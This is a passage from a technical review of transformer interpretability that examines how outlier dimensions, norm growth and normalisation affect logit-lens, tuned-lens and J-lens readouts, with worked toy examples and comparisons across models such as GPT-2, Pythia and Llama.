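In principle, the coordinates of the hidden state are arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get identical outputs. A strong feature should then spread over many coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for what breaks this symmetry in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme. The hidden states had a kurtosis far above 3, and a random rotation brought it to almost exactly 3.

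They tested three explanations:

- LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each its own gain, which depends on the choice of coordinates. A version without either feature produced outliers just as readily.
- Computers round numbers, and storing large and small features in separate coordinates could reduce the errors. But randomly rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, and models trained with a rotation between the layers and the hidden state learned as well as the original.
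- Adam, the optimiser, scales the update to each weight separately, so it treats the stored coordinates differently from other directions. This was the strongest remaining candidate.

In the models trained with one shared rotation, the hidden state had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute. Elhage and colleagues say this suggests, but does not prove, that the Adam optimizer causes the outliers. Adam is also suspected of causing the drift of token vectors, though the two effects need not have the same cause.

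*QuaRot* (2024) rotates hidden states to remove outliers so that models can run on 4-bit numbers, and folds the rotation into the weights so that the output stays exactly the same. The logit lens results would also stay the same, because rotation preserves lengths and dot products. Spreading a value of 100 over many coordinates therefore doesn't reduce the flattening. But standardising would give different results before and after the rotation, even though both versions of the model produce the same output.

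### Models trained without extreme values

Training a model differently can reduce the outliers it develops. Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 with explicit, learned attention biases, and it reached the usual performance without massive activations. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also separates attention sinks from large hidden states, using an attention mask that produces a stronger sink while the hidden states have much smaller norms.

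Qiu and colleagues ran broader comparisons on models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens. A gate here is a learned multiplier that lets the model shrink values directly.

| Training method | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clip values at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Replace normalisation with a function of each coordinate alone | 73 | 2.216 |
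| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention and gated normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping the standard model's values at 100 or below made training diverge. Adding gates lowered both the outliers and the loss, which supports the view that models use outliers as a makeshift way to rescale other values. Some outliers remained in all of these models, and they also remain in two released models with modified attention. Qwen3-Next has no prominent massive activations and its largest value is only 38.5, but coordinate 1572 is still consistently larger than the others. GPT-OSS also has no massive activations, but some of its coordinates are large for most tokens.

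Smaller values in the hidden state don't guarantee a cleaner readout. One of Qiu and colleagues' methods multiplies the state by a learned vector just before the normalisation. The hidden state then has smaller outliers, but the multiplication enlarges them again before the normalisation divides by the state's overall size. If a model has such a vector before its final normalisation, the logit lens has to include it, and the probabilities can flatten as before.

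### Two sets of outliers in Pythia 12B

The question can't be settled for a whole model at once, because outlier dimensions within the same model can differ. Belrose and colleagues found that two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the covariance of the hidden states from then on. The 36 last-layer outliers mostly arise near the end of the model and favour frequent words. Neither study reports whether the two groups overlap.

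The early pair could be massive activations. The pair appears abruptly, as massive activations did in the other models Sun and colleagues studied, and extreme values at a few positions can dominate a covariance. For example, a coordinate that is 2,000 at one position in 2,048 and zero elsewhere has a standard deviation of about 44. Recomputing the covariance without the first token and the delimiters would test this explanation.

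The pair of outlier dimensions also affects trained corrections. When Belrose and colleagues moved tuned-lens translators between layers, the loss rose more if they trained on a layer with the outliers and tested on one without them than the other way round. A translator trained after layer 4, where the outliers are present, can build their large values into its correction. If it is then used before layer 4, it corrects for large values that aren't there.

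### Deleting, rescaling or keeping a coordinate

The safest starting point for the logit lens is to keep every coordinate, because in at least five of the eight models the last-layer outliers are part of the model's prediction. Deleting a coordinate is still useful as a test. Deleting it after the division shows whether $W_U$ uses it, and deleting it before the division also removes its effect on confidence. In the toy state (1, 3, 0, 100) with the original rows, the last coordinate affects only confidence. Deleting it after the division leaves "Paris" at 0.34. Deleting it before the division restores the logits of (1, 3, 0, 0), which are 1.26 for "the", 1.90 for "Paris" and 0 for "Rome", and raises "Paris" to 0.60.

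If deleting a coordinate changes the top word, the next step is to check that coordinate at the last layer. If it is still large there and raises the scores of the same tokens, the early readout was showing part of the model's default prediction, and deleting the coordinate would be a mistake. If later layers have removed it, one can set it to its last-layer average, which is a one-coordinate version of replacing the average state. Setting it to zero is a poor choice unless that average is near zero. For massive activations, it is better to leave out the affected positions, because deleting the coordinates everywhere would also discard ordinary values at other tokens.

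Rescaling is suited to comparing hidden states by angle, where a few coordinates can otherwise determine the result. The means and standard deviations should come from the layer being compared and exclude positions with massive activations. A single value of 2,000 in a long text would inflate its coordinate's standard deviation so much that standardising would nearly erase that coordinate for every other token.

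## Do growing norms matter once the state has been normalised?

In most models, the hidden state gets longer with depth. The final normalisation divides this length out, so growth alone can't change which word the logit lens ranks first. Growth still matters when a researcher leaves out the normalisation or compares updates from different layers, and very short vectors cause a separate problem.

### How fast hidden states grow

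In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. The first token's state instead becomes far longer than the others early on and shrinks again near the end. In some models from EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-Neo and Pythia, norms fall in the later layers.

One likely reason for the growth is that each layer receives only a normalised copy of the state. Cancelling a vector in the running sum requires the state's true length, which normalisation removes, but a layer can make the vector relatively small by adding a longer one. The weights in GPT-2 XL seem to account for at least part of the growth, because the outputs of the feed-forward parts get steadily longer from layer 30 to layer 43 even when the inputs are random and of a fixed size.

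In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward updates grow at about the same rate as the state. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and found that the state grows faster than the updates. Each layer's contribution relative to the state therefore drops sharply around the middle layers and recovers only in the last few. Relative contributions are steadier in the Qwen 3 models.

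Norm growth also depends on where a model normalises. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models of three designs, with 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters. In the table, $f$ stands for an attention or feed-forward part.

| Design | State after the update | Variance of the state with depth, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | norm(h + f(h)) | roughly constant |
| Pre-LN | h + f(norm(h)) | exponential |
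| Peri-LN | h + norm(f(norm(h))) | roughly linear |

Most current models use Pre-LN, while Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use Peri-LN. Before training, the variance in a Pre-LN model grows only linearly, so the exponential growth comes from training.

If the variance grows linearly, the length grows with the square root of depth, so quadrupling the number of layers only doubles it. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves a looser limit for Peri-LN that allows the variance to grow quadratically. The two results are compatible because growth is linear when the updates are unrelated and quadratic when they all point the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the learned gain after the output normalisation can enlarge the updates again.

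The length of the first token's state varies even more between models. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) report in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that, at its peak, this state is 310 times as long as other states in Llama-3.1-8B, 203 times in Mistral-7B, 11 times in Gemma-3-12B, 3.4 to 5.7 times in the Qwen3.5 models and 1.5 to 2.7 times in OLMo 2. They also trained small Gemma 3 models from scratch and found that removing the output normalisation raised the ratio from about 1.5 to 5.5.

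These ratios matter for the correction that replaces a layer's average state with the last layer's average. In Llama-3.1-8B, one first token can outweigh hundreds of other tokens in that average. Gahtan and colleagues ran into a similar problem when measuring how much the states at different layers repeat one another. When they divided each state by its length before averaging, the redundancy they measured in Llama-3.1-8B, relative to a theoretical baseline, rose from 24% to 41%.

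Some newer designs no longer use the plain running sum. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one of them, Attention Residuals, in which the developers of the Kimi models replaced the sum with a learned weighting of earlier layers' outputs. The last state in such a model is no longer an earlier state plus the remaining updates, so the usual justification for the logit lens doesn't directly apply.

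### What the normalisation cancels

As the worked example showed, lengthening a state without turning it leaves the logit lens's output unchanged. In symbols, for RMSNorm and any $\alpha > 0$,

$$\text{norm}(\alpha h) = \frac{\alpha h}{\alpha\,\text{RMS}(h)}\odot g = \text{norm}(h)$$

and the same holds for LayerNorm. Layers inside the model normalise their inputs too, so, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes, their computations depend far more on a state's direction than on its scale.

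Real updates do more than stretch the state. Any update $u$ can be split into a part along $h$ and a part $u_\perp$ at right angles to it, so that $u = a h + u_\perp$. If $a > -1$, then

$$\text{norm}(h + u) = \text{norm}\Big(h + \frac{u_\perp}{1 + a}\Big)$$

Only the part of an update at right angles to the state can change the readout, and it has less effect when the state is longer. In the four-coordinate model used earlier, adding (1, 3, 0, 0) to the state (1, 3, 0, 0) doubles its length but leaves the readout unchanged. Adding (3, −1, 0, 0), which has the same length but is at right angles to the state, gives (4, 2, 0, 0) and puts "the" first.

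A long state is also harder to turn. An update of length 5 can turn a state of length 30 by up to 9.6 degrees, but a state of length 150 by only up to 1.9 degrees. *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (2026) points out more generally that each layer rotates the state less as the state grows, unless the updates grow too. This helps explain why logit-lens readouts often settle in later layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the readouts start to approach the final output at about the depth where the relative contributions drop.

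That settling isn't an artefact, because the model's output step also depends only on direction. But small rotations can still matter to the output. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half changed the output about as much as skipping one in the first half, even though it had little effect on what later layers computed.

### Readouts without the normalisation

Some papers write the logit lens as $\text{softmax}(W_U h)$. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to study how GPT-J answers two-step questions, such as which country *Paradiso*'s author is a citizen of. To compare layers, it rescales each token's probability so that its lowest value across layers is 0 and its highest is 1.

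This rescaling doesn't remove the effect of length. Without normalisation, doubling and then quadrupling the length of the state (1, 3, 0, 0) raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.71 to 0.88 and then 0.98. Rescaling turns these values into 0, 0.63 and 1, which looks like a steady accumulation of evidence.

A change in length alone can even make one word's probability rise and then fall as another word becomes dominant. Suppose the intermediate answer "Dante" has a logit of 10, the final answer "Italy" has a logit of 11, and 50,000 other tokens have logits of 0. The table shows what happens if only the length changes.

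| Length of the state | Probability of "Dante" | Probability of "Italy" |
|---|---|---|
| half | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| original | 17% | 45% |
| three times the original | 5% | 95% |

Zhang and colleagues report a pattern like this, with the intermediate answer peaking in layers 15 to 17 and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. If their code follows the printed formula, growing norms could have produced some of this pattern. But their conclusion also rests on an intervention. They altered the state at each layer to lower the logits of the intermediate answer, and in layers 17 to 19 this reduced the probability of the final answer. Doing the same with an unrelated token had no significant effect.

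Including the normalisation removes the effect of uniform growth, but confidence still isn't fully comparable across layers, because it also depends on how well the state lines up with the rows of $W_U$, and one huge coordinate can inflate the divisor. Some uses avoid this problem by never comparing layers directly. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained random forests to predict whether a model's answer is correct from features of its readouts at every layer, including their entropy (a measure of uncertainty) and the rank of the chosen token. Random forests can learn a separate threshold for each layer. On trivia questions put to three Llama models, the classifiers were right about 78% of the time with either the logit lens or the tuned lens.

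### The last layer's gain and bias

The final normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a gain that the model learned for last-layer states. If some coordinates grow more than others from layer to layer, this gain can be wrong for earlier layers.

Suppose the second coordinate, which holds evidence for "Paris", grows fivefold by the last layer while the first stays the same. The model might learn a gain of 0.2 for the second coordinate and 1 for the others. The last state (1, 15, 0, 0) gives logits of 0.27 for "the" and 0.40 for "Paris". The earlier state (1, 3, 0, 0) gives 1.26 for "the" and 0.38 for "Paris", so the logit lens returns "the" instead of "Paris". A correction that multiplies each coordinate by its own factor before the normalisation, as Nadaf's does, could fix this exactly.

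*LayerRoPE* (2026) gives indirect evidence about how large this mismatch is in practice. It finds that the gains inside a model's layers change with depth in both size and direction. About 99% of the dimensions follow a common path, and a few outlier dimensions cause the change in direction. If the gain that best suits the unembedding varied in the same way, most of the mismatch would be a common factor, which affects confidence but not ranking, and ranking errors would come from a few coordinates. This is only a guess, because the gains in the study prepare inputs for the layers' own weights rather than for $W_U$.

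LayerNorm's learned bias, which favours frequent words in GPT-2 Small, can also correct for something specific to last-layer states. Suppose their first coordinate averages 0.5 too high after normalisation, and the model learns a bias of −0.5 to compensate. At an earlier layer without that excess, the same bias wrongly lowers the logit of "the" by 1.

### Credit for early and late updates

Growth matters more when researchers ask which layer or attention head produced an answer. Suppose the state starts as (1, 0, 0, 0), and an early layer adds (0, 3, 0, 0), which promotes "Paris". Middle layers add (0, 0, 0, 9), and a late layer adds (0, 0, 3, 0), which promotes "Rome". The two cities tie in the final state, (1, 3, 3, 9), which has a root mean square of 5. The updates that promote them are equally long, but the credit each gets depends on the divisor used to normalise it.

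| How the credit is computed | Early update, for "Paris" | Late update, for "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the logit lens when the layer adds the update | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| Update divided by the final state's root mean square | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Update divided by its own root mean square | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first method gives the early update three times as much credit because the state's norm was still small when the update was added. In GPT-2 XL, an update's effect on the logits shrinks about fivefold between layers 5 and 41 if later layers neither reinforce nor cancel it. A plot of logit-lens scores by layer can therefore exaggerate an early update's contribution to the final answer.

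The last method shows which words an update promotes, but not how much the update matters. An update of (0, 0.03, 0, 0) would also get a credit of 2.00. Dividing by the final state's root mean square instead gives equal updates equal credit, and researchers call this direct logit attribution. The credits of the starting vector and all the updates then add up to the final logits, apart from any bias.

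Even this method doesn't show what would happen without the update, because removing it changes the divisor. Suppose the final state is (1, 3, 0, 0) and one attention head contributed (0, 2, 0, 0). Direct logit attribution attributes 1.26 of the logit for "Paris" to the head. Removing the head's output leaves (1, 1, 0, 0), and the logit falls by only 0.48, from 1.90 to 1.41. Yet the lead of "Paris" over "the" falls by 2.05, because the smaller divisor also raises the logit for "the".

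*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this discrepancy for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. On average, direct logit attribution differed from the effect of removing the head's output by 49% of that effect's average size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The paper compared the logit of the correct token, not its lead over other tokens, so part of the error may be a shift shared by all tokens, which wouldn't affect the prediction.

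### Models without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues also removed LayerNorm's varying divisor from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each vector's standard deviation with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model between steps. On a filtered collection of text, the loss of GPT-2 XL rose only from 2.374 to 2.399. The remaining operations in the output step are linear apart from the softmax, so the error of direct logit attribution falls to zero. It was 58% after ordinary fine-tuning with LayerNorm left in place. Attribution patching, which uses derivatives to estimate the effect of swapping internal states, didn't become more accurate.

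In these models, a longer state makes the output more confident, and the models are overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's output fell from 2.86 to 2.53. On the unfiltered text, the modified GPT-2 XL had a median loss of 1.09 but an average loss of 130, because it was extremely confident and wrong on a few sequences.

The first token's state also became much shorter in the models without LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Medium, its norm had reached about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stayed between about 300 and 500 at every layer without it. The training included a penalty for uneven lengths, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without the penalty. Very long first-token states therefore seem to depend on a normalisation that keeps their length from affecting the output directly.

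### Vectors near zero

The cancellation of length fails for very short vectors. To avoid dividing by zero, LayerNorm includes a small constant $\epsilon$:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(h) = \frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}\odot g + b$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates. As $h$ shrinks to zero, the first term vanishes, leaving only the bias $b$, so the logit lens returns the same words whatever direction the vector had.

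Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) encountered this in *Backward Lens* when they applied the logit lens to gradients, which determine how a training step changes a model's weights. In one example, they computed the gradients for making GPT-2 Medium complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". Gradient vectors with norms of about 0.3 to 1.2 gave "Paris" as the top word, while those with a norm of about 0.001 gave the same top three as the zero vector: a comma, "the" and "and".

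The constant $\epsilon$ can explain these results. GPT-2 Medium's vectors have 1,024 coordinates, and its $\epsilon$ is 0.00001. A vector of norm 0.001 has a standard deviation of about 0.00003, but the divisor is about 0.003, so the normalised vector is only 1% as long as usual. A vector of norm 0.1 comes out about 30% shorter than usual, and one of norm 1.2 less than 1% shorter. Ordinary hidden states in GPT-2 are far too long for this to matter. The output of an attention head that adds almost nothing could be short enough to be affected, and so could the difference between two similar states. With RMSNorm and no bias, the effect on a very short vector is to flatten the word probabilities without changing how the words rank.

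Katz and colleagues' remedy is the normalised logit lens, which scales each vector to a standard length before applying the usual readout. With this scaling, more of the readouts in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL related to the word that the training step was meant to teach. But a gradient vector with a norm of 0.001 hardly changes the weights, even if its readout is "Paris". Katz and colleagues therefore colour each entry in their GPT-2 Medium chart by the vector's original norm, to show which words come from vectors large enough to change the weights noticeably.

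## Do corrections report the layer or run ahead of it?

A trained correction can lower its loss by translating what a layer contains into the last layer's coordinates, or by predicting what later layers will add, like the translator in the earlier example that learned to read "Rome" as "Paris". Critics of the tuned lens say it mostly makes such predictions.

### Erasing directions from the lens and the model

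Belrose and colleagues had a related worry, that a trained lens might rely on features that the model ignores. They tested this with a procedure called causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that matter most to the lens. To erase a direction $v$ from a hidden state, they set the state's component along $v$ to its average over the dataset. The influence of $v$ on a function $f$, such as the tuned lens, is the average change in output that this causes:

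$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\Big]$$

where $r(h, v)$ is the state after erasure. An optimiser looks for the direction with the most influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.

Belrose and colleagues then erased each direction from the model's own hidden states and ran the later layers on the result. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model. The model was slightly more sensitive than the lens, since even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

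Their second experiment tests whether the two outputs also change in the same way. If an intervention doubles the lens's probability for "dog", it should raise the model's probability for "dog" too. They took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the state's components along them with those from another, randomly chosen text. Let $S_i$ be the resulting change in token $i$'s log probability in the lens, and $R_i$ the change in the model's final output, each measured relative to the weighted average change over all tokens. The stimulus-response alignment is

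$$\frac{\sum_i w_i S_i R_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i S_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i R_i^2}}$$

where the weight $w_i$ is the model's original probability for the token, so that rare tokens count for little. In Pythia 160M, alignment rose with depth, and it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

These results are good evidence against errors caused by words occurring in the same texts. If a lens read "Rome" as "Paris" for that reason alone, erasing "Rome" would change the lens's output but not the model's. But the results don't show whether a lens runs ahead of the layer. Suppose a model has to name the colour of a planet, and later layers compute "red" from "Mars". Erasing "Mars" then makes "red" less likely in the model's output, and also in the output of a lens that has learned to read "Mars" as "red". A "lens" made of all the remaining layers would do extremely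 well on both tests, even though it would always return the model's final answer.

### Unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether corrections run ahead of the layer, using prompts on which the model must compute a known concept that neither appears in the prompt nor is the next token. On a question that leads from "Mars" to "red", the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 (on a scale of 0 to 100) it returns fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards, the next letter on a protein sequence, and whitespace on a poem. The intermediate concepts sometimes appear in its list, but predictions of the output take the top ranks.

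For a larger comparison, they used six sets of such prompts and counted a concept as recovered if it was among a lens's top $k$ words at any layer. They scored each lens by the area under the curve of the share recovered against the logarithm of $k$, so a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. The J-lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and word associations, and substantial on multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token is a full stop or a line break.

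They also found that, on the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. On models of three sizes, swapping one intermediate concept for another changed the answer to match more often with J-lens directions. The removal test favours the J-lens somewhat, because its directions are chosen for their effect on the output. The swap test is more convincing, because the J-lens vector for "Mars" is built to raise the score of "Mars", and nothing in its construction links it to an answer such as "red".

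When Gurnee and colleagues measured agreement with the model's next-token distribution, the order reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training should ensure, and the J-lens was worst, behind even the plain logit lens through most of the network. They call the J-lens's low agreement a feature. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which applies the J-lens to an Olmo model, likewise warns that the lens's distributions don't measure the next-token distribution, and adds that they aren't evidence that the model uses the information.

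In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from its constant offset, a fixed vector that is the same for every text. Its matrix in those layers is close to the identity, and without the offset its readouts are almost the same as the logit lens's. This fits the finding by Gupta and colleagues that the tuned lens's top words at the first layer are mostly very frequent ones. The tuned lens mostly corrects for the average in early layers and anticipates the answer in later ones, and a single perplexity curve doesn't distinguish these two effects.

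The logit lens can fail much more completely than in these examples. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a passage that alludes to a sport without naming it. At layer 42, the J-lens gives the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returns punctuation with probabilities of about 0.001.

### Why a regression looks ahead

Nanda's explanation is partly that a regression picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept, as in the basketball example. It also involves neurons that switch on only above a threshold. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to switch on a neuron that is off, so it misses the later computation that a strong concept would trigger and reflects only what the state already holds.

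Suppose one coordinate of the state, $x$, stands for "spider". It is 10 in the 1% of texts that are about spiders and 0 in the rest, and later layers pass it on unchanged. A later neuron stays off until $x$ exceeds 7, then adds 4 times the excess to the logit for "8". In texts about spiders, the neuron adds 12.

The derivative of the "8" logit with respect to $x$ is 4 in the texts about spiders and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.04. The regression line passes through the points for both kinds of text, (0, 0) and (10, 12), so its slope is 1.2. For a state with $x$ = 10, the average derivative gives "spider" a score of 10 and "8" a score of 0.4, so the intermediate step ranks first. The regression gives them 10 and 12, which puts the answer first.

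The average matters as much as the derivative here. If someone fitted the J-lens only on texts about spiders, the average derivative would be 4, and "8" would score 40.

### When the two maps coincide

The difference between the two maps depends on how the states are distributed. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* works this out for a function $f$ that takes the state $h$ at one position to the average of the final-layer states from that position on. If $h$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the slope of the best linear fit, in squared error, is

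$$W^* = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

The average Jacobian is an integral of the derivative of $f$ against the probability density $p$ of the states. Integration by parts moves the derivative from $f$ to $p$, as long as $f$ doesn't grow too fast:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,s(h)^\top\big], \qquad s(h) = \nabla \log p(h)$$

For a Gaussian distribution, $s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$. Substituting this gives $\text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$, which is $W^*$ again. So for Gaussian states the average Jacobian and the least-squares slope are the same matrix, however nonlinear $f$ is. For any other distribution, $s(h)$ has an extra term $r(h)$, and the two maps differ by

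$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f(h))\,r(h)^\top\big]$$

If $x$ were Gaussian in the spider example, both slopes would equal 4 times the probability that $x$ exceeds 7, and the J-lens would run ahead exactly as far as a regression does. It avoids this here because the concept is rare and strong, which makes $x$ very far from Gaussian.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* treats the difference between the maps as a bias of the J-lens. It finds that in Qwen3-8B this bias shrinks toward the last layer, and it suggests that the large bias in early layers is one reason early readouts fail. The bias may well contribute, but the least-squares map skips intermediate steps, so removing the bias wouldn't necessarily improve the J-lens. The paper doesn't test this by comparing the J-lens with a least-squares lens.

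A second difference would remain even with Gaussian states. The theorem assumes that the output depends only on $h$, but attention also brings in states from other positions. Call these $u$. If $h$ and $u$ are jointly Gaussian, the same derivation gives

$$W^* = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\Big]\,\text{Cov}(u, h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

The J-lens keeps only the first term. A regression picks up the second term from things that occur alongside the state but don't depend on it, such as the attention head that added "Paris" because of something earlier in the text.

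A method called the template lens gives some idea of how much these differences matter in practice. For each of about 12,700 words, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write passages that end just before the word would appear. They averaged the hidden states at the ends of a word's passages, subtracted the average over the other words, and multiplied the result by an inverse covariance matrix. This would give approximately the J-lens vectors if the states were Gaussian and the output depended on nothing else, but they note that neither condition holds. The template lens sometimes jumps to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does, but on single-token concepts it recovered intermediate steps about as well as the J-lens. The tendency to run ahead therefore isn't equally strong in every method that resembles a regression.

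### What outliers do to the average

Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian argument because transformer states have heavy-tailed outlier features and a few enormous values. They don't work out how this affects each kind of lens, but some consequences seem likely. Squared error gives extreme positions a lot of weight, so if a coordinate is about 2,500 at the first token and 0.2 elsewhere, the first tokens will largely determine its regression slope. The average Jacobian weights every position equally, however large its state. It should therefore describe ordinary positions better than a regression does. It should describe the outlier positions worse, because it would multiply a value of 2,500 by a slope typical of small values.

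Averaging doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the derivatives can be extreme too. Gurnee and colleagues found that the derivatives were sometimes heavy-tailed enough for the choice of average to matter, although the mean and median gave fairly similar results on Sonnet 4.5. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the code published by Gurnee and colleagues skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because those positions have unusual statistics.

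*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* tries a different way to clean up the average. It defines the energy of a pair of positions as the squared size of the Jacobian between them:

$$E_\ell(t, t') = \Big\|\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\Big\|^2$$

A small share of the pairs holds most of the energy. These strong pairs mostly link a position to itself or its neighbours, or involve a few special positions that affect or depend on many others. The paper treats the remaining pairs as noise and builds the J-lens from only the strongest ones.

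It tests this on Qwen3-8B with the same six kinds of task, fitting every version on 200 examples. One measure counts how many consecutive layers, counting back from the last, have the true next token as their top word. The other counts the layer-position pairs where the intermediate concept is among the top ten words.

| Pairs of positions in the average | Layers showing the next token | Places showing the concept, all tasks | Multi-step questions | Multilingual prompts |
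|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 | 16.58 | 40.07 |
| Strongest 50% | 0.98 | 18.60 | 15.58 | 38.53 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 | 16.35 | 48.40 |
| Strongest 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 | 15.78 | 47.38 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 | 13.26 | 31.56 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 | 13.28 | 33.61 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 | 16.75 | 30.44 |

Keeping the strongest 20% raises the average count of places by 18%, but not on multi-step questions, which are the clearest test of unspoken steps. On those questions, the version that uses only later positions does best, and the versions restricted to the same position or the strongest 1% do worst. This fits the idea that a model often retrieves an intermediate concept at one token and uses it at a later one.

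The evidence for filtering is weak. It comes from one model, with no error bars, and a higher count may mean only that the same concept stays visible for longer. The table also has no results for the logit lens or tuned lens, so it doesn't show how much any version improves on them.

### What survives the averaging

If the average Jacobian isn't a regression, what does it pick out? Ostrow and colleagues answer this by multiplying three quantities for each direction $v$ in the hidden state. The strongest direction in the J-lens is the one that maximises

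$$\rho_c(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;a(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect of a small push along $v$ on later final-layer states. $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction of that effect that remains after averaging over token positions, and $\rho_c$ is the fraction of the remainder that is left after averaging over texts. If a push moves the next final state by +2 in some coordinate and the one after it by −2, then $a$ is 2 but $\rho_\tau$ is 0, and the J-lens doesn't detect the direction.

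Tests of the theory used sequences generated by three independent hidden variables. They were run on an ideal predictor, for which everything could be calculated, and on small two-layer transformers. In the first experiment, the variables differed only in how long they tended to keep their value, and the J-lens ranked them in the predicted order in every training run. In the second, the variables cycled through their values at different speeds, and the order was again as predicted, except in one run at the second layer. In the third, a signal in the text sometimes reversed the meaning of a variable. The order still held, but the results were noisier.

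These are toy models, as Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge. If the theory carries over to large models, the J-lens filters a layer more than it runs ahead of it. It favours content with a steady effect, such as the topic of a document, over content that changes from word to word, such as grammatical role. The paper also proposes variants that favour faster-changing content, and these worked on the toy task.

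In four open language models, the average Jacobian looked quite different from the Jacobians of individual texts, so a J-lens reading may not match what the state does in a given text.

### A test on GPT-2

The J-lens has done much worse on GPT-2 than on the Claude models. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 60 held-out prompts, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers. The median rank was between 1 and 43 for the logit lens. For the J-lens, it was in the thousands in early layers and reached roughly 5 to 38 only in the last two. On GPT-2 Medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the two were practically tied at the other.

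A programming error is an unlikely explanation. When the identity matrix replaced the Jacobian, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives matched direct numerical estimates to about one part in a million.

The J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on the five tokens that follow, although it is designed to take later positions into account. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave these tokens was several thousand times lower than the logit lens's. On GPT-2 Medium, the gap was smaller but grew from 5.0 nats for the first of the five tokens to 7.3 for the last.

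Several attempts to improve the J-lens changed its scores but not the outcome. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Skipping the first 16 positions lowered its median rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 1,900, and skipping 32 lowered it to about 400. Gurnee and colleagues saw only a negligible effect on Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that unusual early positions can badly distort the average when the lens is fitted to a small model on little text.

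Setting all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries to zero made the J-lens win at 7 of the 11 layers, but this apparent improvement had nothing to do with what the layers contained. Across all 60 prompts, this version had only nine different top words, all filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries involved two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. A readout that depends on a few coordinates with nearly constant values will return nearly the same list for every text, and if that list consists of common tokens, it will often include the model's next token.

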